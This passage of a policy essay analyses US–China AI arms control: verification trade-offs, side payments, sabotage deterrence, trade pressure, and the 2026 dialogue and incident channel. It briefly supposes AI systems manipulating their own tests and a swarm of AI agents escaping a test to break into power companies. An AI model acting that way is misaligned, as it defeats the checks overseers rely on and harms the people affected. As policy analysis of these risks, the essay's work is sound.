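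A simple example shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 20 more to each state than racing. On the same scale, secretly breaking the limit is worth 60 to a state if it goes undetected and −40 if inspectors catch it. If they catch cheating with probability *d*, cheating is worth 60(1 − *d*) − 40*d* on average. A state will comply only if this is no more than 20, which requires *d* to be at least 40%. If inspections strict enough to reach 40% also reveal secrets worth 12 to each state, the agreement still leaves each state better off by 8. If the secrets are worth 24, each state would be worse off by 4, so both would rather race, although each would comply if it signed.

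AI makes this trade-off worse because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart might also see training methods that would help their own country catch up. According to Kreps and colleagues' edited volume, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" for this reason. Anthropic kept METR's most informative evidence from its commercial competitors and would presumably be even less willing to show it to Chinese inspectors.

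Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials support AI talks with China partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

Inspectors could check only simple quantities, such as the number of chips at a site or the electricity it uses, which are relatively easy to verify without exposing a company's methods. But much of the recent acceleration in AI has come from using chips more efficiently, and Chinese companies rent a lot of their computing power abroad, so these measurements may miss much of the progress.

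### China's position and the fear of second place

Chinese officials support talks about controlling AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping told President Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the official account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September, when a journalist asked whether a dialogue between the two countries was enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither statement mentions slowing AI development.

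China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. American chip controls are an obvious target. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China.

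Some people in Beijing appear to suspect that arms control helps the stronger side win. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a conversation there in which the columnist said that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) likewise assumes that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An anonymous remark and a judgement by two outside scholars are weak evidence of what China's leaders think, but the worry is reasonable because most simple limits would favour one country. The table shows what would happen if China started seven months behind and could advance without copying American models.

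| Limit | What happens to China's position | Who has more reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries halve their pace | It remains equally far behind in capability, and the lag grows to 14 months | China |
| Both stop immediately | It stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts | China |
| Both stop at the current American level | It draws level after about seven months | The United States |

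The two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger and still disagree about the terms of a deal. A compromise might let China advance faster than the United States until both reach the same level, but an American government that values its lead would see this as a large concession.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) suggests that the two countries agree on when to slow AI development instead of setting a permanent pace. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or becoming much better at manipulating its own tests. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development. Wagman, who formerly chaired a risk group in the international campaign against money laundering, argues that neither country has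 to trust the other if cheating is likely enough to be noticed and the consequences are serious enough.

Governments that consider the danger remote might accept her proposal, since they would not expect to have to stop soon. But the leader will usually reach a warning sign first. If it has to stop alone, its rival catches up, and if both have to stop, the rival stays behind. At least one of her warning signs may also have appeared already, since Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew rapidly during 2026.

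### Paying a laggard not to race

A leading state could make second place more attractive by sharing technology with a laggard that agrees not to race. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have studied such bargains. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is somewhat similar. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology under international inspection.

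Suppose winning an AI race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 10. If both sides race, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and the laggard has a 20% chance of winning if no disaster occurs. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 19.6 to the laggard. If it drops out, the leader can take more care and the risk of disaster falls to 10%, but that is worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the laggard, so it races.

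If the leader offers to share technology worth 15 in return for the laggard dropping out, and sharing lowers the leader's own payoff by 15, the laggard can expect 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, which is better than racing. The leader can expect 0.9 × 85 = 76.5, compared with 57.4 from racing. Both gain because a safer project leaves more to share.

A closer rival would demand more. If the laggard's chance of winning were 40%, the leader would have to raise the laggard's payoff from 10 to about 36, instead of 22. China is only about seven months behind and has its own AI industry, so it would need a large offer to accept limits. Most of the states that renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty were much further from having them.

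The main weakness is timing, an example of Fearon's problem. If the leader shares the technology first, the laggard may use it to race. In the example, if the technology raised the laggard's chance of winning to 35%, racing would be worth about 29, and the laggard would break the deal. Something similar happened when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If the leader instead waits until the laggard has given up racing, the leader has less reason to share.

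AI offers a partial solution, because a country can share the use of a model without sharing the model itself. American companies could let Chinese hospitals and factories use their best systems while keeping the systems on American servers. This would be worth most if Horowitz is right that a country gains power mainly by using AI well. The United States could also withdraw access if China raced. But China is trying to build its own chips so that it doesn't depend on American permission, and it probably wouldn't give up its own models for a service that Washington could switch off.

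### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence instead of a bargain. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation among the leading AI powers. Rivals could start by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its models or chips, attack its power supply over the internet, and finally bomb its data centres. To reduce the danger of escalation, the paper recommends making these steps clear in advance and building large data centres away from cities.

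The threat of sabotage has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require anyone to keep a promise. Each state acts in its own interest when it stops a rival from gaining power over it. Katzke and Futerman describe much the same incentive as one of the dangers of racing, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the expectation of sabotage will prevent a race.

Sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a government from pursuing a large prize. Suppose a project costs 20 and success is worth 100. If sabotage stops the project with probability *s*, the project is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 20, so a government will give it up only if *s* is above 80%. If success is worth 1,000, *s* has to exceed 98%. Repeated attacks help, since three independent attempts that each work half the time have an 87.5% chance of stopping the project. But most sabotage would only delay a project, and the victim would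 learn from each attack how to protect itself.

It is also unclear when to attack a rival's AI lab. A government can recognise a uranium enrichment plant and say how much enriched uranium it will tolerate, but a lab whose AI does a slightly larger share of its research each month never crosses an obvious line. An early strike would hit a company that is mostly serving customers, and a later one may come too late.

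A state that expects sabotage may also respond in ways that undermine the threat. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AGI development into three types: protecting or hiding the facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival with offers such as openness or shared technology. Hidden, well-protected data centres would be harder to sabotage but also harder to monitor under a later agreement. A government would find it hard to threaten retaliation against an attacker it can't identify, and it might blame its rival for an accident. Of the three, only reassurance fits well with seeking mutual limits.

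The threat would mainly deter a rush for dominance that outsiders could recognise. It offers little protection against several labs in both countries improving their models at a rapid but ordinary pace.

### Trade pressure

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't agree to stay in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual pacing deal. A government that would gain more from racing than from restraint might still accept a limit if refusing it meant large economic losses.

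An American threat to restrict trade with China works best if both countries consider a lead in AI useful but not essential. If China's leaders believe that second place would leave them at America's mercy, they will accept almost any loss of trade to avoid it. China would need less pressure to accept a deal that let it catch up, but the United States would then be using its economic power to obtain an agreement that ended its own lead.

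China also has to believe that it can avoid the punishment by cooperating. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the chips they could still buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States can't pressure China by threatening to stop sales that it has already stopped or that China doesn't want. It could offer to lift the restrictions in return for a limit, but that would give China the computing power to race if the deal failed.

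Broader trade threats would expose the United States to retaliation. China restricted exports of critical minerals after earlier chip controls, and the leaders left their dispute over rare earths unresolved in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They agreed to maintain a trade truce that was due to expire in January 2027. Restricting trade to secure a limit would put that truce at risk, and both governments would still have to verify the limit.

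### Making military AI recognisable

There is broad agreement in Kreps and colleagues' volume that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want to make AI's military uses distinguishable from its civilian ones, rather than limit how much AI anyone builds. This would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman found with inspections. If military systems ran on separate hardware or carried a mark that outsiders could verify, inspectors could check those systems and leave the rest of the economy alone.

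Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce the standards without a universal treaty. Companies that joined would get access to valuable markets, higher prices from governments, and help paying for compliance. The cartel could start with the few companies that build the most capable models, which is more practical than waiting for every country. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, who considers the speed of the competition itself the danger, also calls for baseline standards, verification and incentives.

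But a state could leave the mark off the systems it most wants to hide, so members would still need a way to search for unmarked ones. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models, and anyone who downloads one can try to remove its mark or adapt it for military use. If the cartel left China out, it would be the kind of exclusive group that China opposed in its 2023 initiative, so China would need a real part in writing the standards.

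Separating military from civilian AI would make a surprise attack less likely and inspections easier. It would not slow companies building superintelligence for civilian customers. A loss of control could start in one of those companies, and the separation would do nothing to prevent it.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow reports. Officials held a first discussion in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 24 September, just before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). China's own statements don't support his claim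 that it agreed.

At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for AI that far exceeds people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both Trump and the Chinese text, which says "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and China promised it in November.

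It is uncertain whether that exchange had taken place by early December. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. A week later, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, still gave the November date and did not report a meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen between those dates, but at a leaders' summit rather than in a session of the dialogue.

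The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escaped a test and broke into Chinese power companies. China might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Washington could stop it from retaliating. But China would have to believe the warning, even though a real attacker could send the same one. And the company would first have to tell the American government about the escape.

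In September, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would qualify for the channel. In November, Bessent said the governments were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

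The Chinese side seems to want more detailed rules. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects for the November talks after speaking to people involved in the negotiations. It suggested that the countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also wanted more countries to take part. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, asked for more in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

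Trump said that he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but they did not define "minimum". On the same trip he rejected strong rules that would control or suppress AI. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That would extend Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and it resembles the confidence-building measures that Horowitz favours. But the official Chinese account of the meeting mentions only human control of AI in general. Bessent also varied his wording between "any military decisions" and "major" actions, which could make a large difference in practice.

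### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

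China may find the compact easier to join than an American plan, although it prefers the United Nations. Xi has already endorsed the principle of human control. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because Coe and Vaynman's problem remains when more countries take part. Trump's opposition to global rules also makes American agreement doubtful, unless the compact is too weak to affect American companies much.

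The table compares the steps governments had taken or proposed by early December.

| Step | Effect on development | Effect on communication |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | None so far | Gives officials a regular occasion to discuss risks |
| Incident channel | None | Could prevent an accident from looking like an attack, once it works |
| "Minimum guardrails" | None until the leaders define them | Signals a shared interest |
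| Human involvement in major military operations | Restricts how militaries use AI, not what anyone builds | May reduce fear of automated attacks |
| Manchester Compact | Little as proposed, though independent checks could support a later limit | Would spread information about risks and incidents |
| American chip controls | Slow China's progress, but not America's | Add to Chinese suspicion of American proposals |

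Only one measure in the table clearly slows anyone's development, and the United States imposed it on China without China's agreement. Bessent argues that American superiority is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, so the administration is trying to stay ahead while it talks with China.

Talks could still lead to restraint later. If the governments agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, they would have part of the definition they need for a limit, and a record of incidents would help them judge how large the danger is. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared requirement would delay careless releases in both countries without settling which should be ahead. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
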